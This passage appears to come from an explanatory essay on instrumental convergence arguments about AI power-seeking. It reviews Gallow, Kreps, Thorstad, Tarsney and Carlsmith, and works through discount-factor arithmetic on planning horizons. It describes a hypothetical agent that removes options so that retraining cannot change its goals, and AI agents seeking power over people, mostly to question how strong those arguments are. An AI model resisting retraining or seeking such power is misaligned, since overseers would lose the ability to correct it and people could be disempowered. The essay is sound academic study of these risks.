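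A bias towards more choices can conflict with survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to many more decisions, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stop. This result also relies on treating similar outcomes as unrelated. An agent that values safety equally after every round gains nothing by postponing it, so it would play only if it preferred death to safety.

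The bias towards preserving desires can make an agent close options. If an agent wants outcome A but expects retraining to make it want outcome B, its future self will choose B if both are available, so the present agent does better by removing B. Kreps's diner, by contrast, never wants a smaller menu, because they want to satisfy whatever taste they turn out to have. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* extends Kreps's theory to people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu because it commits them. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals, and *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it need not.

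An agent that values power may value other things more. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without destroying every competitor if they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They add that the strength of these arguments is still under investigation. In options terms, the agent weighs harm to others against the value of the extra power, and forgoes the power if it cares enough about the harm.

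Tarsney adds that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. Helping one agent achieve its goals may then mean limiting someone else's ability to achieve theirs, so a theory of when AI agents disempower people needs assumptions about both sides' goals.

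Joseph Carlsmith's argument that AI systems may seek power over people, which Thorstad sets out in six steps, relies on power being useful for many goals. Power is useful only if the agent cares about a period long enough to gain it and then use it. Suppose an agent can give up all reward for 1,000 steps and then earn twice its usual reward at every later step. If it discounts at a constant rate, this is worthwhile only when its discount factor γ is above about 0.9993. If it instead weighs all steps equally up to a fixed horizon, that horizon must be longer than 2,000 steps. With a tenfold increase in reward, the requirements fall to a γ of about 0.998 or a horizon of just over 1,100 steps.

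Developers want agents to carry out long projects, so many future agents will probably have horizons long enough for some plans to gain power. But an agent that cares about completing a one-year project need not care about anything after it ends. If gaining power took eleven months, the agent would have only one month left to use it.
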